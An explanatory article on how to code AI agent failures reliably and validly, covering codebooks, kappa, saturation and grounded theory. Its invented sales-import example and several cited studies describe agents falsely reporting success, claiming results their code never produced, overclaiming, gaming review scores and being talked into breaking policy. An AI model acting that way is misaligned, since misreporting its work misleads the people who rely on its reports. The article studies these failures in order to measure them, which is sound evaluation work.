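# Reliability and validity of coding schemes for AI failures

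## What it means to code AI failures, and when a coding is reliable or valid

In the social sciences, coding means reading material such as interviews or newspaper articles and recording which of a set of defined categories each piece falls under. People who evaluate AI systems now code the records those systems leave behind. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a database. When an agent fails, an evaluator reads the record and labels what went wrong, and the counts of those labels appear in published breakdowns of how a system fails. Readers can rely on such a breakdown only if the coding is reliable, meaning that other people given the same records and definitions would assign much the same labels, and valid, meaning that the labels capture what the evaluators say they capture.

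### One transcript, two readings

Take an invented example. A company asks an agent to load a file of March sales into a database and to confirm how many rows it added. The run is short:

1. The agent counts the rows in the file. The tool returns 1,204.
2. The agent runs the import command. The database returns an error: the file has a column named "region", the table has no such column, and the import added no rows.
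3. The agent writes that the connection probably timed out and runs the same command again. The same error comes back.
4. The agent runs the command a third time, without comment, and gets the same error.
5. The agent writes that the March file is loaded and that all 1,204 rows are now in the sales table. The run ends.

Any reader would agree that the task failed, but two equally careful readers may count different failures. The first marks three: the agent repeated a step that had already failed, ignored an error message, and reported a success that had not happened. The second marks only the last two. This reader considers it normal to retry after an error, since connections do time out. The agent ignored the error by making a third attempt, so in this reader's view, marking the repetition separately would count one mistake twice. The readers may also disagree about step 5, where one sees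 a false statement and the other sees a missing check because the agent never looked at the table.

Both readers have read correctly, but they hold different ideas of what "repeats a step" covers. There is some evidence for the second reader's view. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports step repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. The first reader can reply that running the same command three times and getting the same error each time isn't exploration. Someone has to settle this in writing before counts of the label are useful.

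The example's ending is common in practice. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for a run in which the agent claims completion but the state of the environment shows otherwise. On a customer-service benchmark, Advani classified 45 to 48% of failed runs on airline and retail tasks as false successes, compared with 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

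A transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of one run: the task instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. A label is a category of failure that a coder can mark as present or absent, such as "ignored an error message", and a taxonomy is a set of labels and their grouping. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published a widely used taxonomy, MAST, which has 14 labels in three groups. They based it on six expert annotators' reading of runs from systems in which several language models work together. A codebook is the document in which a team defines each label and specifies when to apply it and when not to. A coder is the person or model that assigns the labels.

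Both readings of the sales import are examples of multi-label coding, in which a transcript may receive no labels, one or several. Agent failures tend to lead to further failures, so a single label per transcript is a poor fit. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three annotators read each of 200 failed runs. Before seeing the taxonomy, they described in their own words what had gone wrong. They then assigned every label that applied.

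### What labels add to a pass rate

Most evaluations report a pass rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes, which is easy to calculate and compare. Labelling failures is slow. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Roig explains that a score of 75% does not show whether the other 25% of attempts fail at random or systematically, recoverably or disastrously. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that both score zero on a task, one because of a minor syntax error and the other because it deletes an entire branch of a code repository.

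Sometimes the reason for a failure changes what the score means. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and nearly all its messages in those transcripts were some form of refusal. Its pass rate on these tasks therefore doesn't show what it could do if it tried. Among the other models, one failed by making repetitive tool calls, another by wavering between approaches, and a third by declaring that it had exhausted every option.

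The fault can also lie outside the agent. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark of simulated airline customer service and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks, including expected answers that contradicted the airline's own policy document. When they removed those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score on the remaining tasks, but simulated customers who pressed for an exception persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often as they persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash.

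Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe coding as turning unstructured records into structured data. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad a question for its answers to be counted, but a reader can check a narrower one, such as "Did the agent fail because a tool was missing?", by looking for a definite sign like the message "command not found".

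Labels are measurements too, and a team that distrusts its pass rate has no obvious reason to trust its labels, particularly when a language model assigns them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this objection but argue that imperfect labels still provide information that outcomes cannot. That seems right, but only for labels that somebody has checked. Kirgis and colleagues accordingly ask evaluators to compare labels with human annotators' judgments, preferably on transcripts that were not used to write the definitions. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the manual review in its own case study would have benefited from a tighter protocol for recording which features were present and how often.

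### Reliability in content analysis

Researchers who use content analysis, a method most common in communication studies, have dealt with this problem for decades. Trained people systematically read or watch material and turn it into data by following shared instructions. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles about an election each portrayed the challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. As with the sales import, the worry is that the ratings might reflect the observers' habits rather than the articles.

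In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Klaus Krippendorff separates three kinds of reliability. Stability, the weakest, means that a coder who labels the same transcripts again some weeks later produces the same labels. A coder with a peculiar idea of what counts as "repeats a step" can still be perfectly stable. Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, requires different coders, working independently from the same instructions, to produce the same labels for the same material. It is a stronger test because it detects both inconsistency within each coder and differences between coders. Accuracy, the strongest, is the match between the labels and a trusted standard. Such a standard is rarely available, since a team that already had the correct label for every transcript would not need to code them. Most studies therefore measure reproducibility, using agreement between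 coders.

People who code agents have an advantage over people who code newspapers, because they can check some labels against what actually happened. One query to the sales table would show whether the agent's report of success was false. Advani could make this kind of check on a second benchmark, in which agents write "success" or "fail" into a database at the end of a task and automated tests check what changed in the environment. But no query can establish whether the third import attempt was a repetition or part of ignoring the error. A taxonomy will often contain both kinds of label, and a team can test the accuracy of the first kind but can only measure agreement between coders on the second.

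Agreement is evidence of reproducibility only under certain conditions. Krippendorff requires coders to work without discussing the task with each other and to rely only on the written instructions. Coders who discuss hard cases, know each other well, or have had thorough but undocumented training will agree more often, but the instructions will be no clearer to the next team. If the two readers of the sales import talk it over and settle on three labels, they have a reasonable final answer for that transcript, but they haven't learned what a third reader would mark working alone with the codebook.

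### Coders who agree and are wrong

In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity. If coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. But agreement does not establish validity, because two coders can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Suppose a team, to save time, shows its two coders only the agent's last message. Both read the agent's claim that all 1,204 rows are in the table, and both mark "no failure". Over a hundred such runs, they might agree every time and count zero false successes, because they pass each one as a real success. A second pair of coders, working independently from the same instructions, would get the same result, so the coding is excellent by the test of reproducibility.

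*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers agents that carry out research tasks and write up their own work. Many of their failures do not show in the final report. An agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that, according to its logs, it never ran. The experts who built the taxonomy therefore read the execution logs, code and data files alongside the report.

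Access to the whole transcript does not remove the problem if the coders share a weakness. Advani used five language models from 2024 and 2025 as coders (LLM judges) and asked each whether the agent had completed its task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of false successes from true ones, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64. The errors also ran in one direction. Under all 25 combinations, the judges rated runs as more clearly failed when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. On the customer-service tasks, confident closing language misled them. High agreement among coders with this bias would not show that their codings were valid. To find the error, a team needs another kind of evidence, such as the state of the database.

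### Why raw agreement misleads when most labels are absent

The share of decisions on which two coders match is a misleading measure of agreement for failure labels. Most labels are absent from most transcripts, so coders can match often just by marking labels absent.

Suppose two coders check 100 transcripts for a rare failure, such as deleting data without permission. Each marks five transcripts, and they mark none in common. They agree on the other 90, but only that the failure is absent. Two people who each marked five transcripts at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Artstein and Poesio work through an example with the same proportions, using two kinds of utterance in dialogue, and also conclude that 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

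A chance-corrected coefficient takes this into account. The analyst estimates how often the coders would agree by chance, given how often they use each label, and then calculates what share of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. The best-known such coefficient is kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse. For the two coders above, who never marked the same transcript as a failure, kappa is about −0.05. If four of each coder's five marks had been on the same transcripts, raw agreement would have been only eight points higher, at 98%, but kappa would have been about 0.79, which is fairly good agreement.

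Correcting for chance also gives the scale a meaningful zero. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that two coders can reach 0% raw agreement only by disagreeing about every item, which independent coders would hardly ever do, so a reader has no baseline against which to judge a figure of 80 or 90%. Researchers disagree about how best to estimate chance agreement, which is why kappa has rivals such as Krippendorff's alpha.

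Percent agreement can change little while kappa changes a lot. Cemri and colleagues compared a language model's labels with those of their human experts. With worked examples in its prompt, the model agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions, and kappa was 0.77. Without the examples, agreement fell only to 89%, but kappa fell to 0.58. Judged by the percentages alone, the examples would seem a minor refinement.

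In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) reports that an LLM judge grading 54 model outputs matched the author's own labels between 66.7 and 98.1% of the time, depending on the kind of label. Most of those figures were at or near what a judge would score by always giving the most common answer. The judge identified none of the outputs that Reynolds had labelled as safety risks. The set is small and the labels are one person's provisional judgments, so the result doesn't show how LLM judges perform in general. It does show that a judge can have high raw agreement with a human coder while missing every risk the coder marked.

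## Choosing what to label and deriving the categories

A team has to decide what coders will label before it can measure whether they agree. It has to choose how much of a transcript each label covers, whether labels describe what went wrong or why, how many labels a transcript may receive, how to arrange the labels, and how to derive the categories. Each of these choices can change the counts for the same transcripts.

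### Transcripts, steps and spans

A label can apply to a whole transcript, to one step, or to a span, which is a stretch of text or consecutive steps that the coder marks. In the earlier sales import example, the agent ran a failing command three times and then reported success. A coder who labels whole transcripts records "ignored an error message" once. A coder who labels steps might record it twice, for the second and third attempts, and a coder who labels spans would mark both attempts as one span.

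Whole-transcript labels suit a team that wants to know what share of runs contain a failure, since each run counts once regardless of length. But they don't show a developer where to look, and two coders can agree on a label while thinking of different events. Step labels solve both problems but take longer to assign, and long runs can dominate the totals. An agent that makes the same mistake 40 times in one run adds 40 to the count. Span labels match the extent of a failure most closely, but coders have to agree on where it begins and ends as well as on what to call it.

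Published collections label different units. According to a comparison in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the MAST taxonomy classifies failure modes in runs, TRAIL marks the spans that contain errors, and Who&When identifies one decisive step. The paper's own taxonomy, ARFT, uses two units. The coder writes up each problem separately, with evidence such as a log line or a file name, but the published counts include each failure pattern at most once per transcript. This is a sensible default because a team that has recorded where each problem occurs can still calculate transcript counts, but not the reverse.

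### Symptoms and causes

A label can describe a symptom, such as "reported a success that had not happened", or a cause, such as "does not understand database errors". A reader can see that symptom by comparing the agent's message with the tool's output. Developers want to know causes so they can fix them, but a coder usually has to infer the cause, and the transcript may not contain enough evidence to identify it.

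In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed code changes) from 40 GitHub repositories of agent software and sampled 385 faults for close reading. Each fault could receive a type, a symptom and a root cause from three separate lists. In several cases the symptom was a poor guide to the cause. Half of the faults that showed up as odd agent behaviour came from how the software tracked its state. Failures to pass errors along properly caused 42% of the faults that showed up as unhandled exceptions, so a coder who inferred these two causes from the symptoms alone would have been wrong about half the time.

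Shah and colleagues could also consult the accepted fix, which shows what the developers changed. Someone coding a transcript rarely has a fix to consult, so it is safer to label symptoms first and record a cause in a separate field only where the transcript supports one. The ARFT team similarly places less confidence in labels that require a judgment about the agent's reasoning than in labels that a file or log can confirm.

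### One label or several

*AgentRx* labels each of 115 failed runs with one critical failure step and one category. With a single label per run, the category shares add up to 100% and each failure has one identified place to intervene. But coders need a rule for deciding which step is critical. In the sales import, it could be the third identical attempt, because the agent had already seen the command fail twice. It could also be the false report, because without it somebody would have known to fix the missing column.

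ARFT's totals show how much can depend on that rule. Its 800 transcripts carry 12,712 pattern labels, or about 16 each. Keeping one per transcript would discard 94% of the labels, and the resulting breakdown would mostly reflect how coders chose which label to keep. Allowing several labels avoids this but brings back the double counting that the two readers of the sales import disagreed about.

As a compromise, ARFT gives each problem one pattern or none, but a transcript can have many. During development, the team used the "none" option to track how often problems fitted no pattern, and added a pattern when the same unlabelled behaviour kept appearing.

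A codebook that offers only "present" and "absent" also needs a rule for labeling doubtful cases. ARFT separates failures that are described as established in the analysis of a transcript from those described with qualifications. For "frame-lock", in which an agent gets stuck on a narrow set of hypotheses, there are 184 established cases and 309 qualified ones. The pattern occurs in 23% of transcripts if only established cases count, and in 62% if qualified cases count as well.

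### Lists, trees and grids

A flat list is the easiest arrangement to use while it is short, but longer lists usually need grouping. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped 25 subcategories under nine categories and three phases of work: locating a software fault, repairing it, and iterating and validating. A nested list lets a team report the broader categories when the narrow ones are too rare to compare. But each label has only one place in the list, so grouping by phase separates similar mistakes that happen in different phases.

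ARFT deals with this by crossing two axes. One axis is the stage of research at which a failure appears: planning, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing or review. The other is its root cause:

- **Grounding:** claims do not match the evidence.
- **Depth:** the agent reasons shallowly or fails to change its plan.
- **Integrity:** the agent takes shortcuts or overclaims.
- **Engineering:** code or infrastructure breaks.

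Of the 45 patterns, 37 fall within the grid and fill 19 of its 24 cells. The other eight, such as gradual drift from the original goal, span several stages and sit outside the grid. The depth column groups frame-lock during planning, fiddling with minor settings during execution, and four kinds of weak self-review, patterns that a list organised by stage would separate.

Crossing the axes can also make one behaviour fit two categories. An agent in the ARFT study compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network, wrote in its review section that the network was "almost certainly broken", and still opened its abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. The paper classifies this as contrary evidence acknowledged and then ignored, a pattern assigned to the analysis stage with integrity as the root cause. It fits equally well under flaws identified in review but not fixed, a pattern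 assigned to the review stage with depth as the root cause. Two careful coders could therefore assign different root causes to the same event, and the event counts twice if both patterns apply.

In ARFT, a coder who picks a pattern has also picked its stage and cause. Shah and colleagues instead label fault type, symptom and cause independently. Their 34 fault types, 12 symptoms and 12 causes need 58 definitions but allow 4,896 combinations, so they could look for the combinations that recur. Each independent list also needs a category for cases that fit nowhere else in it. The published fault-type counts add up to 370 and the symptom counts to 352, although the sample has 385 faults. Data and validation errors, the most common symptom, make up 22.7% of the 352 but would be 20.8% of all 385.

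### Categories from theory or from the data

A team can begin with an existing list of categories or with a model of how agents work, such as one that divides them into memory, planning and action. This makes results comparable with earlier work from the start, but some failures may not fit the model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, give the example of agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out. A taxonomy organised by module has no good label for this failure because it lies between planning and action.

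Categories drawn from the data fit the material better, but they also reflect how that data was selected. Of the 370 faults that Shah and colleagues assigned to a type, 155 concern infrastructure, and the largest single category, with 72 faults, covers software dependencies and environments. In ARFT, engineering failures make up only 7.9% of the labels. This difference is unsurprising because Shah and colleagues used bug reports about agent software, while ARFT's labels describe what agents did on research tasks. A bug tracker also contains only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably includes few quiet failures such as false success.

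Many teams will want to combine categories from earlier work with categories drawn from their own transcripts. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running different agent benchmarks under the same conditions, combines failure categories from earlier benchmarks with patterns that recurred in the team's own traces. Its categories cover errors in deciding what to do and in carrying it out. With a mixed list, it helps to record where each category came from, because an imported category that no one ever assigned means something different from one drawn from the transcripts.

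### Grounded theory step by step

ARFT, the *AgentRx* categories and the agentic-fault taxonomy were all developed using grounded theory, a method that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers who use it build categories from the data instead of testing ideas they already hold.

The work begins with open coding, in which the analyst reads a transcript closely and gives each notable event a short name without choosing from a list. Lu and colleagues built AutoTraceGT, a system in which language models do this work. Under its instructions, a code should name a kind of behaviour rather than an action. If an AI system requests the same directory three times, "requests directory listing repeatedly" is a poor code and "re-examines same ground without advancing" is a good one. The coder may not use ready-made terms such as "hallucination" and must rewrite any code that it could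 have written before reading the log. For the sales import, an analyst might write "retries without using the error" and "reports the plan as the result".

In all the steps that follow, the analyst uses constant comparison, which means comparing each new event with the earlier ones that carry the same code and deciding whether the code still holds. Suppose the next transcript shows an agent that retries after a real timeout and succeeds. A broad code such as "repeats a step" would now cover both a sensible retry and a blind one, so the analyst would split it. A team could settle the dispute between the two readers this way and use the two transcripts as examples in the definition.

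In the next stage, axial coding, the analyst groups related codes into categories and notes how the categories connect. In the final stage, selective or theoretical coding, the analyst organises the categories around a few central ideas. Shah and colleagues grouped faults in model configuration and in the handling of API tokens as problems of integrating the language model. They then placed their categories under four parts of an agent system: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools, and infrastructure. Two of the researchers read the 385 faults in batches of 25 and met after every batch to settle unclear cases and revise their guidelines. The kappas of 0.83 and 0.86 in their account of the method measure agreement on which repositories to include and how to classify them, not on how to label the faults.

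Merging categories needs as much care as splitting them. Lu and colleagues trace one AutoTraceGT category, "edit application errors", through ten versions of a codebook. It began with nine examples, absorbed ten proposed categories and ended with 84 examples, including edits to the wrong file, broken indentation and duplicated code. Their prompt for comparing categories includes the test of whether a fix for one problem would also fix the other. A check on indentation would not stop an agent from editing the wrong file, so by that test the category is probably too broad.

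### When to stop reading

Analysts stop deriving categories when new transcripts no longer produce any, a point they call saturation. Saturation does not guarantee that the categories are complete, because a sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of *n* transcripts contains no case of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure in 2% of transcripts and a sample of 150, that chance is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, and it rises quickly for rarer failures.

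| Share of transcripts with the failure | Missed by a sample of 50 | Missed by 150 | Missed by 385 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 61% | 22% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 47% | 15% |

These figures are for one particular failure. If there are 20 different failures, each independently present in 2% of transcripts, a sample of 150 will miss one of them on average, and the chance of missing at least one is about 63%. Seeing a failure once may not be enough, since constant comparison requires at least two cases. A failure present in 2% of transcripts has about a 20% chance of appearing no more than once in a sample of 150.

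As a rule of thumb, a team needs to read about 3/*p* random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, where *p* is the proportion of runs in which the failure occurs. That means 150 transcripts for a failure in 2% of runs, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Reading at random is therefore a poor way to find categories for dangerous but rare behaviour, and a team does better to search for that behaviour or start from theory. The rule assumes that the sample represents the runs the team cares about, so reading 150 transcripts from one model gives little assurance about another.

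The sample size of 385 is the standard number for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence, which is unrelated to whether the sample contains every kind of fault. Liu and colleagues give the same justification for reading 150 of the 329 tasks that at least one of their three tools failed, although the formula gives a margin of about six points for that sample.

Saturation also depends on the analyst's stopping rule. AutoTraceGT reads 30 transcripts per round and stops when additions make up less than 20% of its changes to the codebook in two successive rounds, so it can stop while new categories are still appearing. With one model, it stopped after three rounds (about 90 transcripts) on a customer-service benchmark and after six (about 180) on a software benchmark, each with about 2,000 transcripts. A random sample of 90 transcripts has a 16% chance of missing a failure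 that occurs in 2% of them overall. When Lu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10%, one model needed seven more rounds on average. In another test, they removed the instruction to prefer merging categories over adding them, and the codebook met the stopping rule with 26 categories instead of 20.

Instead of writing "saturated", a team can give readers details they can check, such as how many transcripts it read, how it chose them, and how common a failure would have to be for the sample to probably include it.

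### How ARFT reached its 45 patterns

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives two accounts of ARFT's origin. The main text describes experts who read complete transcripts, recorded whatever failures they saw, and grouped and refined them until no new ones appeared. An appendix traces the patterns to free-form notes that an AI judge wrote without a list. The two accounts may describe different stages, but if the judge's notes were the main source, a failure that the judge tends to overlook was less likely to become a pattern.

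Two of the 45 patterns hardly occur. Among 800 transcripts, there is one established case of "review score hacking" and three of "hallucinated reviewing", in which an agent invents errors in sound work. The main text justifies keeping both patterns because they reflect observed behaviour, but the appendix calls the cases borderline and describes genuine hallucinated reviewing as "unrepresented". Both categories seem to come more from what somebody expected to find than from the transcripts.

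To test whether people could apply the taxonomy consistently, three experts independently labelled a stratified sample of 50 transcripts covering all eight combinations of model and agent software. They then added, merged and clarified categories before labelling again. After five rounds they reached a kappa of 0.85, which is high. But the paper describes only one sample, so the experts appear to have relabelled the same transcripts each round.

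If so, the figure shows that three people who had revised the definitions together could apply them the same way to the cases that had prompted the revisions. It doesn't show how well they would agree on new transcripts, or how well newcomers would agree using only the written definitions. Some of the improvement over the rounds may come from remembering how the group had settled particular cases. A further round on 50 unseen transcripts, with no changes to the taxonomy afterwards, would have separated the effect of memory from that of better definitions. The sample also provides little evidence about rare patterns, since a random 50 of the 800 transcripts would have only about an 18% chance of including any of the three cases of hallucinated reviewing.

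### What it means to recover a human list

Lu and colleagues tested AutoTraceGT against human lists of failure modes for three benchmarks: household tasks in a simulated environment (ALFWorld), questions for a general assistant (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop). Its categories covered 75.0%, 73.7% and 90.9% of the human failure modes, respectively. The study's other three sets of transcripts did not come with human lists. The percentages are best read as approximate because they do not correspond to whole numbers of listed categories. For example, 75% of ALFWorld's 15 categories would be 11.25.

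GPT-5 judged which categories matched. Two graduate students checked 100 of its judgments, and their kappas with it were 0.66 and 0.76. They jointly changed eight of the judgments, seven of them from no match to match, so generous matching is unlikely to explain the result. People and a language model derived many of the same categories from the same transcripts, which is good evidence that those categories do not depend on one team's habits.

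Recovery is much weaker evidence of completeness, because a failure that both analyses miss does not lower the score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that leading language models may share blind spots. A human list is not a definitive standard either. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* that scoring open coding against a fixed list contradicts its purpose, which is to discover things nobody has listed. AutoTraceGT produced 17 categories with no human counterpart. The two students judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were failures. This supports the argument, though the students worked from the system's own definitions, excerpts and notes, which presented the case for its categories.

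A long list of codes also covers more than a short one. Chen and colleagues pooled the codes that four people and four machine coders had drawn from 127 online messages, and measured how much of the pool each coder covered. A machine coder told to produce an excessive number of codes covered 78.7%, more than the same coder without that instruction. When they gave the coder an irrelevant conversation, it still covered 35.6%. Part of that coverage came from the coder's own codes, which were in the pool, but its overlap with the other coders was still 15.6%, because some codes are general enough to match almost any list.

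This also makes another of AutoTraceGT's results harder to interpret. A simpler method, in which the model made one pass over as many transcripts as fitted into its input, recovered only 54.5 to 63.6% of the human failure modes. It also produced fewer categories per benchmark, 10 to 12 compared with AutoTraceGT's 13 to 20. AutoTraceGT may have done better because of its repeated comparisons, because it read more transcripts, or because its list of categories was longer.

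Two lists of categories can also match while the people using them disagree about individual runs. On GAIA, AutoTraceGT recovered 73.7% of the human failure modes, but its categories covered the experts' written explanation of what went wrong in only 58.0% of runs. Lu and colleagues recommend treating its categories as hypotheses for people to review. A complete codebook costs $0.74 to $1.91 with GPT-5-mini, so a team that has finished its own list can easily afford a second one and read the transcripts behind any category missing from the first.

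## Writing the codebook and training coders in rounds

Two coders can use the same list of categories and still disagree about where each category ends, as the two readers of the sales import did over "repeats a step". A team sets those boundaries in its codebook and then has to check whether other people read the wording the same way, which they usually don't at first. When three of the experts who developed the MAST taxonomy first applied it independently, their kappa was 0.24.

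### What goes into an entry

The best-known format for a codebook entry comes from public health research. *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis* (MacQueen, McLellan-Lemal and Kay, 1998) gives each entry six parts: the name of the code, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. MacQueen and colleagues generally use several coders, partly to measure agreement and partly because some projects have too much text for one person.

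Coders use the brief definition for quick reference and the full one for hard cases. For agent failures, the instructions on when not to use a label are probably the most valuable part, because neighbouring labels often share symptoms. Cemri and colleagues point out that information can be missing because one agent withheld it, another agent ignored it, or the system lost part of the conversation. MAST has a separate label for each cause, so a coder who sees that information is missing needs to know what else to look for in the transcript before choosing one.

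A codebook entry is more useful if its examples include a near miss, a case that looks like the failure but doesn't count. Coders rarely disagree about clear examples, so an entry with only those gives them little help with the cases they do disagree about.

### An entry for "repeats a step"

MAST defines step repetition as "unnecessary reiteration of previously completed steps". This leaves the main judgment, whether the repetition was unnecessary, to the coder. Read literally, "completed" also excludes the sales import, which never completed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applies the same taxonomy but words the definition slightly differently, so that the agent repeats "previously executed steps without progress". The sales import fits that definition, so whether the transcript gets the label can depend on whether the codebook says "completed" or "executed".

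"Without progress" is the better test, but it still flags an agent that sensibly retries after a timeout and times out again. The following entry relies on criteria a coder can check in the transcript.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Repeats a step |
| Brief definition | The agent performs the same action again when nothing in the transcript gives a reason to expect a different result. |
| Full definition | Two actions are the same if the agent calls the same tool with the same input, or with changes that cannot affect the result, such as extra spaces. Judge by the tool's output and by what has changed since, and disregard the agent's own explanation. |
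| Apply when | The agent repeats an earlier action and none of the exceptions below holds. One repeat is enough. Apply the label even if "ignored an error message" also applies. |
| Do not apply when | (a) The last result pointed to a temporary problem, such as a timeout, and the agent has made no more than three attempts in total. (b) Something that the action depends on has changed since the last attempt. (c) The agent is checking whether a running process has finished. |
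| Example | An import fails because the table has no "region" column. The agent runs the same import again without changing the file or the table. |
| Near miss | An import fails because the connection timed out. The agent runs it again and it succeeds. |

Under this entry, the first reader of the sales import was right to mark the repetition. The second attempt already counts as repetition because the error named a missing column and the agent had changed nothing before retrying. Coders go by the tool's output, even though the agent wrote that the connection had probably timed out.

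The second reader's objection about double counting is still valid. This team records both labels and can later count how often they occur together. Another team could mark only "ignored an error message" when an agent repeats a step after an error. Either rule can produce consistent labels if the codebook includes it. The limit of three attempts is also arbitrary, but without a set limit, each coder will choose their own.

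### The cycle of coding and revision

A team finds the weak points of its entries by trying them on transcripts, in rounds:

1. Each coder labels the same small set of transcripts alone, using only the codebook.
2. The team calculates agreement before anyone discusses the cases.
3. The coders go through their disagreements and look for the cause of each. Sometimes one of them missed a line in the transcript. Sometimes the definition allows two readings.
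4. The team rewrites the definitions that allow two readings. A missed line needs no new rule.
5. The coders label fresh transcripts, which played no part in the revision, and the team calculates agreement again.

Suppose that in the first round an agent opens the same settings file at step 4 and again at step 60. One coder marks "repeats a step" because the file has not changed. The other doesn't, thinking the agent was refreshing its memory. The first coder is right under the codebook entry, but the discussion may persuade both that re-reading a file is harmless, and the team adds a fourth exception. In the next round, an agent opens one file twelve times in a row, which shows that the new exception is too broad. The team could not have learned this from the transcripts that prompted the exception.

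In MacQueen and colleagues' process, one or two people draft the list of codes and the whole team reviews the definitions. Two or more coders then code the same text as a check, which they repeat periodically during the work. In *Codebook & Team Coding*, a university lab's guide, two coders instead develop the codebook in parallel, beginning with a few transcripts that look as different as possible. Varied transcripts help expose weak definitions, but a random sample is better for the published agreement figure, which should describe ordinary cases in their usual proportions.

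Coders can also record how sure they are. For *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025), three annotators independently identified the decisive error and its cause in each run, separated the cases they were fully confident about from those they had any doubt about, and then reviewed the doubtful cases together. Recording confidence reveals weak definitions even where coders happened to choose the same label. A team also needs to look at cases where two coders were confident but disagreed, because each had a clear but different reading of the definition.

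According to Simply Psychology's *What is Thematic Analysis?*, some researchers want some coders not to know the research question. Removing the model's name from agent transcripts is an easy way to blind coders partially. A coder who expects one model to get stuck in loops will be quicker to see a loop in its transcripts.

### MAST's three rounds

Cemri and colleagues followed much the same cycle. They started with 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems that worked on programming and mathematics problems. Six experts did the open coding and stopped at saturation. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. Reading all 150 in that time would have left about eight minutes per transcript, so the experts probably divided the set.

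Three experts then tested the first version of the taxonomy.

| Round | Transcripts | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five from the original collection | 0.24 |
| 2 | Another five, each from a different system | 0.92 |
| 3 | Another five | 0.84 |
| Later test | Runs from two systems that had no part in building the taxonomy | 0.79 |

After the first round, the coders rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted labels until they agreed on whether each failure was present in each of the five transcripts. They used different transcripts for the second round to avoid testing the taxonomy on the cases they had used to revise it. Over the three rounds, they spent about ten hours resolving disagreements, not counting labelling time.

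The paper's headline kappa of 0.88 is the mean of 0.92 and 0.84, the kappas from the last two of three rounds. The introduction reports it for 15 transcripts, but that is the total for all three rounds, whose mean kappa would be 0.67. Cemri and colleagues were right to leave out the first round, because it tested a version of the taxonomy they later replaced, so the 0.88 comes from ten transcripts. With 14 labels, each coder made 140 yes/no decisions. A diagram in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, has 15 labels, including "inefficient sequential execution", which is missing from the final list. If the coders used those 15, each made 150 decisions.

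A rough calculation shows how much a few decisions matter. Suppose that two coders each mark a failure as present in one decision out of five. They would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of decisions. If they disagree on *d* of the 70 decisions in a round of five transcripts, then

kappa = 1 − (*d*/70) / 0.32.

On these assumptions, a kappa of 0.24 means about 17 disagreements, 0.92 means about two, and 0.84 means about four. The fall from the second round to the third reflects only about two decisions, too few to show that agreement got worse. The rise after the first round is far larger. Easier transcripts may explain some of it, but the revision almost certainly helped.

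Ten transcripts reveal very little about rare labels. A failure that occurs in one transcript out of 20 has a 60% chance of being absent from all ten, and the coders may then agree perfectly that it is absent without having used its definition. Information withholding makes up only 0.85% of the labels in the full dataset, which the team later labelled with a language model, so it may not have appeared in the ten transcripts at all.

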